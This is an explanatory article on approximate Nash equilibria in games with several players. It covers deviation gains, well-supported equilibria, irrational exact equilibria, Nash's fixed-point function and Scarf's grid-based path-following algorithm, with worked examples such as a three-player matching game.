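# Epsilon-approximate Nash equilibria in n-player games: how they are computed and how far they can lie from exact equilibria

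## What is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, and how is a player's gain from deviating measured?

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, a player may still be able to gain this way, but by no more than epsilon, a small positive number. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, but his proof gives no practical way to find one. With three or more players, the probabilities in an equilibrium can also be irrational, so a computer cannot print them in full. Algorithms for such games therefore usually aim for an epsilon-equilibrium. How hard it is to find one is a separate question from how much can be learned from it about the game's exact equilibria.

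### Games, mixed profiles and expected payoffs

A normal-form game has a finite set of players, each with a finite list of pure strategies. All players choose a pure strategy simultaneously, and a table gives every player's payoff for each combination of choices. The payoffs are rational numbers so that a computer can read them.

Three players each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each player receives 1 if they get what they want and 0 otherwise.

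| Choices of players 1, 2, 3 | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 | Payoff to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No row gives all three players a payoff of 1. If players 1 and 2 both get 1, all three choices agree, so player 3 gets 0. In this game, a player who gets 0 can always get 1 by switching. Every row therefore has at least one player who gains by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

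A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. A mixed profile x consists of one mixed strategy for each player, and x_i,j is the probability that player i plays strategy j. The players randomise independently, so the probability of each row in the table is the product of the probabilities of the strategies in that row. Player i's expected payoff u_i(x) is the average of player i's column, weighted by these row probabilities. If all three players toss fair coins, every row has probability 1/8 and each player's expected payoff is 1/2.

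By Nash's theorem, every finite game has at least one mixed profile that is an equilibrium. The proof represents equilibria as fixed points of a continuous function.

### The deviation gain

Let x_-i stand for what everybody except player i does in the profile x, and let u_i(j; x_-i) be the payoff player i expects from playing the pure strategy j while the others stay put. The deviation gain is the difference this switch makes:

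g_ij(x) = u_i(j; x_-i) − u_i(x)

A player's gain from deviating can be positive, zero or negative. A mixed profile is an exact equilibrium when no player can gain by switching to a pure strategy.

But a player could also switch to another mixed strategy, and there are infinitely many of those. Luckily they add nothing. Suppose player i switches to a mixture that plays strategy j with probability y_j. The expected payoff of the mixture is the average of the pure payoffs u_i(j; x_-i) with weights y_j, so the gain from the switch is

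y_1 · g_i1(x) + y_2 · g_i2(x) + …

The gain from a mixed deviation is a weighted average of the gains from pure deviations, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If no player can gain more than epsilon from a pure deviation, then no player can from a mixed one, so checking pure deviations is enough.

If y in the same formula is player i's current mixture, nothing changes and the gain is zero. A player's deviation gains therefore always average to zero when weighted by the player's own probabilities. At an exact equilibrium none of these gains is positive, so every strategy the player uses must have a gain of exactly zero, and a player who mixes is indifferent among the strategies in the mixture.

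Let p, q and r be the probabilities with which players 1, 2 and 3 choose 1 in an equilibrium of the matching game. If q is above one half, player 1 must play 1. Player 3 then plays 0, and player 2, who wants to match player 3, also plays 0, which contradicts q being above one half. The same argument with 0 and 1 swapped rules out q below one half, so q is one half. Since player 2 is mixing, player 2 must be indifferent between 0 and 1, so r is one half. Player 3 is then also mixing and indifferent, so p is one half. The only equilibrium is therefore for each player to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability.

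Checking whether a given profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium takes time polynomial in the length of the payoff table and the number of digits in the profile, even when finding such a profile is hard. The expected payoff u_i(j; x_-i) is the sum of player i's payoffs from playing j, each multiplied by the probabilities of the other players' choices. One pass through the table yields all of these expected payoffs, and the gains follow by subtraction.

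The length of the payoff table is exponential in the number of players, as Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. If each player has two strategies, the table holds 24 payoffs for three players, 10,240 for ten, and more than 32 billion for thirty. "Polynomial time" for a normal-form game always means polynomial in the length of this table.

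### Allowing a gain of epsilon

An epsilon-equilibrium is a mixed profile in which no player can gain more than epsilon by deviating. An exact equilibrium is the case epsilon = 0, and a 0.01-equilibrium is also a 0.1-equilibrium.

Suppose player 2 in the three-coin example now chooses 1 with probability 0.6, while players 1 and 3 still choose it with probability one half. Player 1's expected payoff is 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.5. Always choosing 1 would match player 2 with probability 0.6, a gain of 0.1. Players 2 and 3 each face a fair coin, so every strategy earns them one half and neither can gain by deviating. The largest gain any player can make is therefore 0.1, so the profile is a 0.1-equilibrium.

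Player 2 moved away from equilibrium, but it is player 1 who now has an incentive to deviate. A player's gain from deviating depends on how well their strategy responds to the others' strategies, so one player's error can appear entirely in another player's gain.

A gain of 0.1 is meaningful here only because payoffs in this game run from 0 to 1. If the payoffs were in pounds and we rewrote them in pence, the players' incentives and the exact equilibrium would stay the same, but the gain would become 10. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) state in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs leaves the gains unchanged, while multiplying the payoffs by a positive number c multiplies the gains by c. Without a fixed scale, anyone could turn a bad profile into an epsilon-equilibrium for any positive epsilon by scaling down the payoffs.

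Payoffs are usually shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the rest of this discussion assumes this unless a game comes with its own scale. Epsilon is then a fraction of the full payoff range. Every strategy profile is a 1-equilibrium, because no player can gain more than 1 by deviating, so epsilon is informative only when it is well below 1.

The additive version is standard, but Chen and colleagues also define a relative version, in which each player gets at least a fraction 1 − epsilon of the best available payoff. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change whether this condition holds, but adding a constant can.

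### Bad strategies with small probabilities

An epsilon-Nash equilibrium allows a player to use even the worst possible strategy, as long as the probability is low enough. Suppose a player has two strategies, one with payoff 1 and the other with payoff 0 whatever the others do, and plays the second with probability 0.01. The player's expected payoff is 0.99, so switching entirely to the first strategy would gain 0.01. If the other players have nothing to gain by deviating, this is a 0.01-equilibrium.

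A well-supported epsilon-equilibrium closes the loophole by requiring every strategy played with positive probability to have an expected payoff within epsilon of the best response's. The profile with the worthless strategy does not qualify for any epsilon below 1. The bent-coin profile is a 0.1-equilibrium but only a 0.2-well-supported one, because player 1 chooses 0 half the time, which earns 0.4 when choosing 1 would earn 0.6.

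Every well-supported epsilon-equilibrium is an epsilon-equilibrium, because a player's payoff is an average over strategies that each fall at most epsilon short of the best. The converse fails, as the example shows, but a repair exists. For two-player games with payoffs in [0,1], Chen and colleagues turn any (epsilon²/8)-equilibrium into a well-supported epsilon-equilibrium in polynomial time:

1. For each player, mark the strategies that fall at least epsilon/2 short of the best response. Moving all the probability on them to the best response would raise the player's payoff by at least epsilon/2 times that probability. The player can gain at most epsilon²/8, so the marked strategies carry a total probability of at most epsilon/4.
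2. Set the marked strategies to zero and spread their probability over the remaining ones.
3. The opponent's change shifts the payoff of each of a player's strategies by at most epsilon/4, and hence the difference between any two of them by at most epsilon/2. A strategy that now trails another by more than epsilon must have trailed by more than epsilon/2 before, so step 1 marked it and step 2 removed it.

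Converting an epsilon-equilibrium into a well-supported one with a given tolerance requires a smaller starting epsilon when there are more players. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that in an r-player game with payoffs up to 1, an epsilon-equilibrium yields a well-supported one with the larger tolerance √epsilon · (√epsilon + 1 + 4(r − 1)). For three players and a target tolerance of 0.1, the starting epsilon must be about 0.00012. For anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends only on how many of the others choose each strategy, *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) gives a conversion to a well-supported epsilon-equilibrium that starts from an epsilon²/(4n)-equilibrium, where n is the number of players.

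This loss matters little if an algorithm can reach high precision quickly, because squaring a small epsilon only roughly doubles the digits needed to write it down. But if the algorithm can only reach a fixed epsilon such as 0.1, the conversion is nearly useless.

Chen and colleagues value the well-supported form because it compares strategies two at a time, making it much easier to reason about one small part of a game. The names in the original papers can be confusing. Daskalakis and colleagues call the well-supported form an "epsilon-Nash equilibrium" and the plain one an "epsilon-approximate Nash equilibrium". Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, also uses "epsilon-Nash equilibrium" for the well-supported form.

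### Why not ask for an exact equilibrium?

A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an exact equilibrium whose probabilities are rational. Once we know which strategies each player uses with positive probability in some equilibrium, the remaining conditions are linear: the strategies in use must all give the same expected payoff, the unused ones must give no more, and the probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. They are linear because player 1's expected payoff from a pure strategy is a weighted sum of player 2's probabilities, and vice versa. A linear system with rational coefficients that has a solution also has a rational one, and Chen and colleagues note that the number of digits needed to write it is at most polynomial in the size of the game.

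In the stag hunt, one of Goldberg's examples, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both hunters and gives each a payoff of 8, while a hare gives a payoff of 1 to whoever hunts it. If the other hunter chooses the stag with probability s, a hunter's expected payoff is 8s from choosing the stag and 1 from choosing the hare. The game has two equilibria in which both hunters choose the same animal for certain, and a mixed one in which these expected payoffs are equal, so 8s = 1 and each hunter chooses the stag with probability s = 1/8.

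With a third player, the indifference conditions are no longer linear, because player 1's payoff depends on the joint choice of players 2 and 3, and the probability of a joint choice is the product of their individual probabilities. For k players, the conditions are polynomial equations of degree up to k − 1, which need not have rational solutions even when their coefficients are rational.

Nash already had an example, a simplified poker game for three. A much smaller one comes from Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*. Three players have two strategies each, and all payoffs are 0, 1 or 2. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the probabilities with which they play their strategy 0. Orzech and Rinard first rule out every profile in which some player does not mix. At an equilibrium all three must therefore be indifferent, which gives three equations:

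- player 1: 2x₂ − x₂x₃ − 1 = 0
- player 2: x₁x₃ − x₁ − 2x₃ + 1 = 0
- player 3: 3x₁x₂ − 1 = 0

Eliminating x₁ and x₂ leaves x₃² + 3x₃ − 1 = 0, whose only positive solution is x₃ = (√13 − 3)/2, about 0.303. The other two probabilities, about 0.566 and 0.589, also involve √13. This is the game's only equilibrium, so no profile of rational probabilities is an exact equilibrium.

Orzech and Rinard show that every three-player game with two strategies per player and integer payoffs has an equilibrium that can be written with rational numbers and square roots. This result does not extend to four players. They construct a four-player game with payoffs 0, 1 and 2 whose only equilibrium consists of roots of degree-six polynomials that cannot be written using only arithmetic and square, cube or higher roots.

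Symmetry does not guarantee an equilibrium with rational probabilities either. *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) contains a three-player anonymous game with two strategies whose only equilibrium has every player using irrational probabilities.

A program that must give its answer in fractions can therefore only approximate an exact equilibrium. In Orzech and Rinard's three-player game, suppose we round the equilibrium probabilities to 0.566, 0.589 and 0.303. The indifference equations then fail slightly, the worst by about 0.0005, and the largest deviation gain is just under 0.0003. Since payoffs in that game run up to 2, this is a 0.00015-equilibrium on the scale from 0 to 1. More generally, for every epsilon above zero, Daskalakis and colleagues obtain an epsilon-equilibrium by rounding an exact one to multiples of a suitably small fraction.

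### Small gain and small distance

In the rounded profile, no player can gain much by deviating, and the probabilities are close to those of an exact equilibrium. The definition of an epsilon-equilibrium requires only that the gains from deviating be small.

Here, the distance between two profiles means the largest difference in any single probability. It is 0 when the profiles are identical and 1 when some player always uses a strategy in one profile and never uses it in the other. From here on, epsilon measures a player's gain from deviating, and delta measures distance. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) describes an epsilon-equilibrium as almost at equilibrium, which it distinguishes from being near one.

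In the matching game, when epsilon is small, every epsilon-equilibrium is close to the exact equilibrium, in which all three players toss fair coins. The profile with the bent coin has a largest gain of 0.1 and lies at distance 0.1 from the exact equilibrium. In every 0.01-equilibrium, all three probabilities lie within 0.0103 of one half. If player 2's coin favored heads by more than that, player 1 would have to play heads almost always to match it. Player 3 would then have to play tails almost always, and so would player 2, who wants to match player 3. Player 1 would then almost always fail to match player 2 and could gain far more than 0.01 by switching to tails, so the profile would not be a 0.01-equilibrium.

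The definition does not guarantee such a link in other games. Goldberg compares the situation to finding a root of a polynomial f of odd degree, which always has a root, though the root may be irrational. One can look for a number r at which f(r) is close to 0, or for a number r that is close to a true root. For f(r) = r⁹, the only root is 0. At r = 0.1, the value of f is only one billionth, but r is still 0.1 away from the root, because the polynomial is flat around 0.

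A profile close enough to an exact equilibrium has small gains from deviating, because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. Etessami and Yannakakis add that, for any game and any epsilon, there is a distance delta that keeps the gains within epsilon and takes only polynomially many bits to write down. For games with three or more players, there is no such assurance that a profile with small gains is close to an exact equilibrium.

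The right kind of approximation depends on its use. Small gains from deviating are enough if the question is whether players have much reason to change strategies. If the equilibrium is meant to predict how often a player uses some strategy, closeness to an exact equilibrium matters, because a profile with small gains might give a badly wrong frequency. Gains are also easier to check, since they can be computed from the payoff table, while the distance is measured to an exact equilibrium that may be unknown.

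### How small is small?

Results about epsilon-equilibria depend heavily on how epsilon compares with the size of the game. The encoding size of a game is the number of bits needed to write it down, with every payoff as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are in binary. The payoff 3/8, for instance, takes six bits: 11 for the numerator and 1000 for the denominator. Epsilon has an encoding size as well. If n stands for the size of the game, three scales of epsilon matter:

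| Epsilon | Bits to write it, roughly | Value at n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | log n | 0.05 |
| 2^-n | n | about one millionth |
| 2^-(2^n) | 2^n | a decimal point, then more than 315,000 zeros |

An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to 1/epsilon can reach an epsilon of 1/n in about n steps, but it would need about 2^n steps to reach 2^-n.

*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) states the usual, stricter convention. Epsilon is given in binary as part of the input, and an efficient algorithm must run in time polynomial in the size of the game and in log(1/epsilon). Under this convention, it is reasonable to ask for epsilon = 2^-n, which corresponds to asking for n correct binary digits, because it adds only about n bits to the input.

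Etessami and Yannakakis proved that in three-player games, a profile can be at distance almost 1 from every exact equilibrium even when no player can gain more than 2^-(2^n) by deviating. An epsilon of this size is called doubly exponentially small. At n = 20, writing it down takes about a million bits, but repeated squaring reaches it in only n steps, starting from 1/2.

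## How does finding an equilibrium become finding a fixed point?

The proof of Nash's theorem uses a function that takes any mixed profile of a game and shifts some of each player's probability towards strategies that would have given that player a higher payoff. The game's equilibria are exactly the function's fixed points, the profiles it leaves unchanged, so an algorithm can find an equilibrium by looking for a fixed point. A profile that the function barely moves is an epsilon-equilibrium, though epsilon can be larger than the distance moved.

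### Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem of 1910 states that every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) illustrate the theorem with a cup of coffee. However you stir it, some point ends up where it began.

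The same notes show that the theorem fails if any one of its conditions is dropped. Turning a flat ring about its centre moves every point, but a ring has a hole and so is not convex. Adding 1 moves every point of the number line, which is unbounded. Halving moves every number in the interval from 0 to 1 if the interval excludes 0, the only number that halving leaves unchanged. On the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included, adding a half and dropping the whole-number part of the result moves every point, but this function jumps at one half.

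The set of mixed profiles in a game is convex, closed and bounded, as the fixed-point theorem requires. It is convex because mixing two probability distributions gives another distribution, and it is closed and bounded because probabilities run from 0 to 1 with both ends included. In the three-player matching game, a profile consists of the probabilities p, q and r with which the three players choose 1, so the set of profiles is a cube.

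We still need a continuous function whose fixed points are equilibria. Mapping each player's strategy to a best response doesn't give one, because best responses can jump and need not be unique. In the matching game, player 1's best response jumps from 0 to 1 as q passes one half, and at exactly one half every strategy is a best response. Nash's first proof got around this with Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a set of points to each point. A year later, *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave a simpler proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem.

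### Nash's function

Write φ_ij for the deviation gain g_ij(x) if it is positive, and for 0 otherwise. Let S_i be the sum of φ_ij over all of player i's strategies. Nash's function F changes the probability x_i,j to

F_ij(x) = (x_i,j + φ_ij) / (1 + S_i)

The numerator adds each strategy's positive gain to its probability. These numerators sum to 1 + S_i, so dividing each by 1 + S_i makes the new probabilities sum to 1. All players update at once, each responding to the old profile.

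In the profile with the bent coin, where player 2 chooses 1 with probability 0.6, the only positive gain is the 0.1 that player 1 would get by always choosing 1. The function moves player 1's probability of choosing 1 from 0.5 to (0.5 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), about 0.545. Players 2 and 3 have nothing to gain, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.5.

At an exact equilibrium no gain is positive, so every φ_ij and every S_i is zero and the formula returns x_i,j unchanged. Every equilibrium is therefore a fixed point.

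For the converse, suppose that x is a fixed point. Any player i's gains average to zero when weighted by the player's own probabilities, so at least one strategy that the player uses has a gain of zero or less. (Nash picks the "least profitable" strategy in use.) For this strategy φ_ij is 0, so the function divides its probability by 1 + S_i. That probability is positive and doesn't change, because x is a fixed point, so S_i must be zero and player i has no profitable deviation. The same holds for every player, so x is an equilibrium.

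Since F is continuous, it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, so the game has an equilibrium. But the argument doesn't show how to find it. Yannakakis warns that repeatedly applying a function of this general kind may not converge. In the matching game, for example, the profile with the bent coin starts at distance 0.1 from the only equilibrium. After ten applications of Nash's function, the probabilities are about 0.37, 0.25 and 0.33, and the distance has grown to about 0.25.

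### Weak and strong approximate fixed points

Etessami and Yannakakis distinguish two things that "approximate fixed point" could mean for a function F and a tolerance epsilon:

- A weak approximate fixed point is a point x that F moves by less than epsilon, so that no coordinate of F(x) differs from the same coordinate of x by epsilon or more.
- A strong approximate fixed point is a point within epsilon of some x* that F does not move at all.

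The profile with the bent coin moves by about 0.045, so it is a weak approximate fixed point for a tolerance of 0.05. But it lies 0.1 from the equilibrium, so it is a strong approximate fixed point only for tolerances above 0.1.

The fixed points of Nash's function are the equilibria of the game, so a strong approximate fixed point is a profile near an exact equilibrium. A weak approximate fixed point corresponds to an epsilon-equilibrium, which Etessami and Yannakakis prove with explicit bounds in both directions.

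### From small gains to a small movement

Suppose x is an epsilon-equilibrium. Multiplying out the formula for Nash's function gives

F_ij(x) − x_i,j = φ_ij − F_ij(x) · S_i

Here φ_ij is at most epsilon. S_i is a sum of at most n such terms, so it is at most n · epsilon, and F_ij(x) is a probability, so it is at most 1. The function therefore moves no coordinate by more than (n + 1) · epsilon. The profile with the bent coin is a 0.1-equilibrium with n = 2, so the bound is 0.3, well above the actual movement of 0.045.

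### From a small movement to small gains

This direction is harder, because a small movement could in principle come from large gains that cancel out in the division. Let c be 1 plus the payoff range, which is the largest difference between any one player's highest and lowest payoffs, and let epsilon be at most 1. Etessami and Yannakakis show that if Nash's function moves x by less than

epsilon² / (4c²n³)

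then x is an epsilon-equilibrium.

Equivalently, the probability x_i,j changes by (φ_ij − x_i,j · S_i) / (1 + S_i). For this change to be small, φ_ij must be close to x_i,j · S_i, so each strategy's positive gain must be roughly proportional to its probability. A strategy with a negative gain has φ_ij = 0, so it fits this pattern only if the player hardly uses it or S_i is small.

S_i is at most n times the payoff range, so 1 + S_i is at most nc. Multiplying the permitted movement by nc shows that φ_ij and x_i,j · S_i differ by less than epsilon²/(4cn²) for every strategy. The proof then splits into cases according to how much the player uses the losing strategies, those with a negative gain.

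1. Suppose the player plays some losing strategy with probability at least epsilon/(2cn²). Its φ_ij is zero, so x_i,j · S_i alone must be below epsilon²/(4cn²). Dividing by the probability leaves S_i below epsilon/2, and no single gain can exceed the sum.
2. Suppose instead that the player plays every losing strategy with a smaller probability than that. There are fewer than n of them and each loses less than c, so their losses, weighted by their probabilities, add up to less than epsilon/(2n). The weighted gains must balance the weighted losses, so they are equally small. Now take the strategy with the largest gain.
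   - If its probability is above 1/(2n), its gain must be below epsilon, or its weighted gain alone would be too large.
   - If its probability is 1/(2n) or less, then x_i,j · S_i is at most half its gain, because S_i is at most n times the largest gain. The other half must be below epsilon²/(4cn²), which puts the whole gain below epsilon.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, c is 2. If each player has two strategies and epsilon is 0.1, the permitted movement is 0.01/128, or about 0.00008. With ten strategies each, it falls to about 0.0000006.

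Daskalakis and colleagues have a second proof, which splits into cases by the total probability of the losing strategies instead of looking for a single losing strategy that the player uses often enough. Their constants give about 0.0002 in the two-strategy case, which is slightly more generous, with the same dependence on epsilon squared.

No proof could remove the square from the bound. The earlier player who uses a worthless strategy with probability 0.01 could gain 0.01 by dropping it, but Nash's function lowers that probability only to 0.01/1.01, a movement of about 0.0001. In general, if the player uses the worthless strategy with probability η, the possible gain is η and the movement is about η². The rest of the bound is much stricter than this example needs. With η = 0.1, the function moves the profile by 0.009, over a hundred times the 0.00008 that the theorem requires.

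As with well-supported equilibria, squaring epsilon only roughly doubles the number of bits needed to write it in binary. For two strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, keeping gains to at most 2^-20 requires a movement below 2^-47. Finding an epsilon-equilibrium and finding a weak approximate fixed point of Nash's function are therefore equivalent up to polynomial time, and converting between them changes only the tolerance, not the profile.

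### What a grid search needs

Scarf's algorithm finds weak approximate fixed points by evaluating the function on a grid of rational points. The function must be exactly computable at those points, and its values between them must not be drastically different.

Nash's function can be evaluated exactly in time polynomial in the size of the game and of the profile. Computing the gains from the payoff table and applying the formula takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparisons with zero. Rational probabilities therefore give rational results, such as 6/11 for player 1 in the matching game. Etessami and Yannakakis call a class of functions with this property polynomially computable if the domain is also described by linear inequalities that can be computed in polynomial time, as the set of mixed profiles is.

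The function must be polynomially continuous, which limits how much it can change between grid points. For every tolerance epsilon, there must be a distance delta such that any two points closer than delta have images closer than epsilon, and the number of bits needed to write delta must be polynomial in the sizes of the game and of epsilon. Ordinary continuity guarantees some delta, but it could be so small that the grid coordinates would need exponentially many digits.

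Daskalakis and colleagues give an explicit bound for Nash's function. Take a game with r players, n strategies each and payoffs between 0 and U, and change no probability by more than delta. Then:

- each expected payoff changes by at most U · r · n · delta;
- each gain is a difference of two expected payoffs, so it changes by at most twice that amount, and so does its positive part;
- the sum S_i of n positive parts changes by at most n times as much again.

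The denominator in Nash's function is at least 1 and the quotient is at most 1, so the quotient changes by no more than the sum of the changes in x_i,j, φ_ij and S_i. That sum is at most (1 + 2U · r · n · (n + 1)) · delta.

For the matching game, the factor in front of delta is 37, so on a grid with steps of one millionth, the images of neighbouring points are within 0.000037 of each other. Such a grid has about 10^18 points in the cube, so a search should avoid visiting them all. In other games, U can be exponentially large in the size of the game because the payoffs are written in binary, and the function can then be exponentially steep. It is still polynomially continuous, because the factor has only polynomially many digits.

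Continuity also shows that strong approximation implies weak approximation. In the matching game, if x is within delta of a fixed point x*, then F(x) is within 37 · delta of x* and therefore within 38 · delta of x. For example, F moves a profile within 0.001 of the equilibrium by at most 0.038. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that the implication holds for every polynomially continuous class of functions, provided the strong approximation uses a suitably smaller tolerance.

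The reverse implication, that a point the function barely moves is near a fixed point, holds for contractions. A contraction multiplies the distance between any two points by at most β, for some fixed β below 1. If it moves x by m, then x lies within m/(1 − β) of its fixed point. Applying a contraction repeatedly leads to its fixed point, so the outward drift in the matching game shows that Nash's function is not a contraction in general. For games with three or more players, a profile that Nash's function barely moves can be far from every equilibrium.

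### Other functions with the same fixed points

Nash's function is one of many that work. *Nash and Walras equilibrium via Brouwer* (Geanakoplos, 2003) modifies the best-response map so that Brouwer's theorem applies directly. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* presents it, each player picks the mixed strategy that maximises their expected payoff against the old profile, minus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared changes in their own probabilities. The penalty makes the choice unique and continuous. The gain from a step towards a profitable deviation grows in proportion to the step, while the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough step gains more than the penalty takes away. A player with a profitable deviation will therefore change strategy, which means that only equilibria are fixed points.

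Etessami and Yannakakis also use a function from a 1993 paper by Gul, Pearce and Stacchetti. The function adds each strategy's expected payoff to its probability, subtracts the same number t_i from all of player i's totals, and replaces negative results with zero. The number t_i is chosen so that player i's results sum to 1. At a fixed point, every strategy that player i uses has an expected payoff of exactly t_i and every unused one has a payoff of at most t_i, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

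All of these functions have the same fixed points, but they move other profiles by different amounts. In the profile with the bent coin, player 1's probability of choosing 1 goes from 0.5 to about 0.545 under Nash's function, to 0.55 under Geanakoplos's and to 0.6 under the function of Gul and colleagues. The amount can also depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. If the payoffs of the matching game were 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1, Nash's function would raise this probability to 10.5/11, or about 0.955.

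The difference can be large near an equilibrium. For the player who uses a worthless strategy with probability 0.01, Geanakoplos's function removes all of that probability in one step, while Nash's function removes about a hundredth of it. For a given game, if Geanakoplos's function moves a profile by less than epsilon, no player can gain more than a constant times epsilon by switching strategies. The square in the bound for Nash's function therefore comes from the choice of function, not the difficulty of the game.

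A tolerance for weak approximation therefore means something only when the function is specified. A tolerance for strong approximation does not depend on the function, because it limits the distance to an exact equilibrium, and the fixed points of all these functions are the game's equilibria.

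## How does Scarf's algorithm find an approximate fixed point?

In *The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping* (1967), the economist Herbert Scarf gave the first practical method for approximating the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. The method divides the domain into small cells and moves from cell to cell, evaluating the function at one new point per step. After finitely many steps, it reaches a cell in which every point is a weak approximate fixed point. If the function is Nash's and the cells are small enough, any profile in that cell is an epsilon-equilibrium.

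Mathematicians before Scarf had also proved Brouwer's theorem by dividing the domain into cells and showing that the number of suitable cells is odd, so at least one must exist. Scarf replaced the counting with a path that leads to a suitable cell. Etessami and Yannakakis trace the idea to the Lemke-Howson algorithm of 1964, which finds an exact equilibrium of a two-player game by following a path that never branches. Ivanov (2017), in *Beyond Sperner's lemma*, points out that Witold Hurewicz had used path-following as early as 1929, and that the counting proof is easy to turn into a path-following one. But Scarf mainly wanted an algorithm, and his proof of Brouwer's theorem was a by-product of his work in game theory.

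Scarf's version uses "primitive sets" of points. In 1968 Harold Kuhn reformulated it using a regular grid, which is easier to picture and program, and most later accounts follow Kuhn.

### Cutting the domain into cells

The algorithm works on a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions. The points of the d-dimensional simplex are the lists of d + 1 non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The simplex is a line segment for d = 1, a triangle for d = 2 and a tetrahedron for d = 3. Each point in the triangle has three coordinates (a, b, c), and each corner has one coordinate equal to 1 and the others equal to 0.

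The mixed profiles of a game usually form a shape other than a simplex, such as the cube in the three-player matching game. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore enclose the set of profiles in a larger simplex and extend the function to it. The extended function first moves any outside point into the set of profiles and then applies the original function. Its values all lie in the set of profiles, so it has no new fixed points.

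Now choose a whole number N and mark every point of the simplex whose coordinates are multiples of 1/N. In the triangle, joining neighbouring grid points gives N² small triangles. In higher dimensions it is less obvious how to join them up. Kuhn used a subdivision that Hans Freudenthal had described in 1942, and its cells have a simple recipe:

1. Start at a grid point.
2. Move an amount 1/N from one coordinate to the next one in the list, with the first coordinate following the last. There are d + 1 such moves.
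3. Make each of the moves exactly once, in any order. Every coordinate has then gained 1/N once and lost it once, so the last move leads back to the start.

The d + 1 points on this round trip are the corners of a cell if they all lie in the simplex. For example, with N = 4 and coordinates in quarters, one round trip is (2,1,1), (1,2,1), (1,1,2) and back to (2,1,1). Each coordinate takes only two values on a round trip, and these differ by 1/N, so two points of the same cell never differ by more than 1/N in any coordinate.

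The recipe also makes it easy to find the neighbouring cell. Swapping the moves just before and just after a corner replaces that corner and keeps the others. The new corner is the sum of the two corners next to the old one on the round trip, minus the old one. Replacing (1,1,2) in the example gives (2,1,1) + (1,2,1) − (1,1,2) = (2,2,0). A program can therefore store only the current cell and compute the next one when needed, without listing the whole subdivision.

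### Labelling the grid points

Each grid point v gets a label from 1 to d + 1, which is the index of the first coordinate that the function F decreases. F must decrease some coordinate unless v is a fixed point, because the coordinates of v and of F(v) both sum to 1, so if one goes up, another must go down. The search could stop at a fixed point, but to complete the labelling, Etessami and Yannakakis label a fixed point with the index of its largest coordinate, taking the smallest index in a tie.

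Under this rule, a grid point on the side of the simplex where coordinate j is zero never has label j, because a coordinate that is zero cannot decrease. The corner where coordinate i equals 1 therefore has label i, since all its other coordinates are zero.

A cell is fully labelled if its d + 1 corners carry all d + 1 labels. F decreases the first coordinate at one corner of such a cell, the second at another, and so on. If the cell is small and F is continuous, F must also move all the corners in nearly the same direction and by nearly the same distance, which is possible only if it moves them very little.

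### Sperner's lemma and the walk through doors

Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that any labelling that satisfies the boundary condition has an odd number of fully labelled cells, and hence at least one. We can picture the proof as a walk through a building. Each cell is a room, and each of its walls is the face formed by all but one of its corners. A wall is a door if its d corners carry the labels 1 to d, each exactly once. In the triangle, rooms are the small triangles, walls are their edges, and doors are the edges with one end labelled 1 and the other 2.

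How many doors can a room have?

- A fully labelled room has one door, opposite the corner with label d + 1.
- A room whose corners carry the labels 1 to d but not d + 1 has two doors. One label appears twice, and leaving out either of the two corners that share it gives a door.
- Any other room has no doors, because it lacks at least one of the labels 1 to d.

The algorithm enters the building through an outside door. If the room is fully labelled, it stops. Otherwise the room has exactly one other door, so the algorithm leaves through that one and continues in the same way. The walk therefore cannot get stuck in a room that isn't fully labelled.

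The walk also cannot return to a room it has visited. Suppose it did, and consider the first room it enters for a second time. The walk used both of that room's doors on the first visit, so it must come back either from the room just before it on the walk (or the outside, if the walk started in this room) or from the room just after it. If it came from the room before, it would have revisited that room even earlier. If it came from the room after, it would have either revisited that one earlier or turned straight back through the door it had just used, which the rule forbids. Talman (1980), in *Variable Dimension Fixed Point Algorithms and Triangulations*, credits this argument to Carlton Lemke. Since the number of rooms is finite, the walk must end, either in a fully labelled room or by leaving through another outside door.

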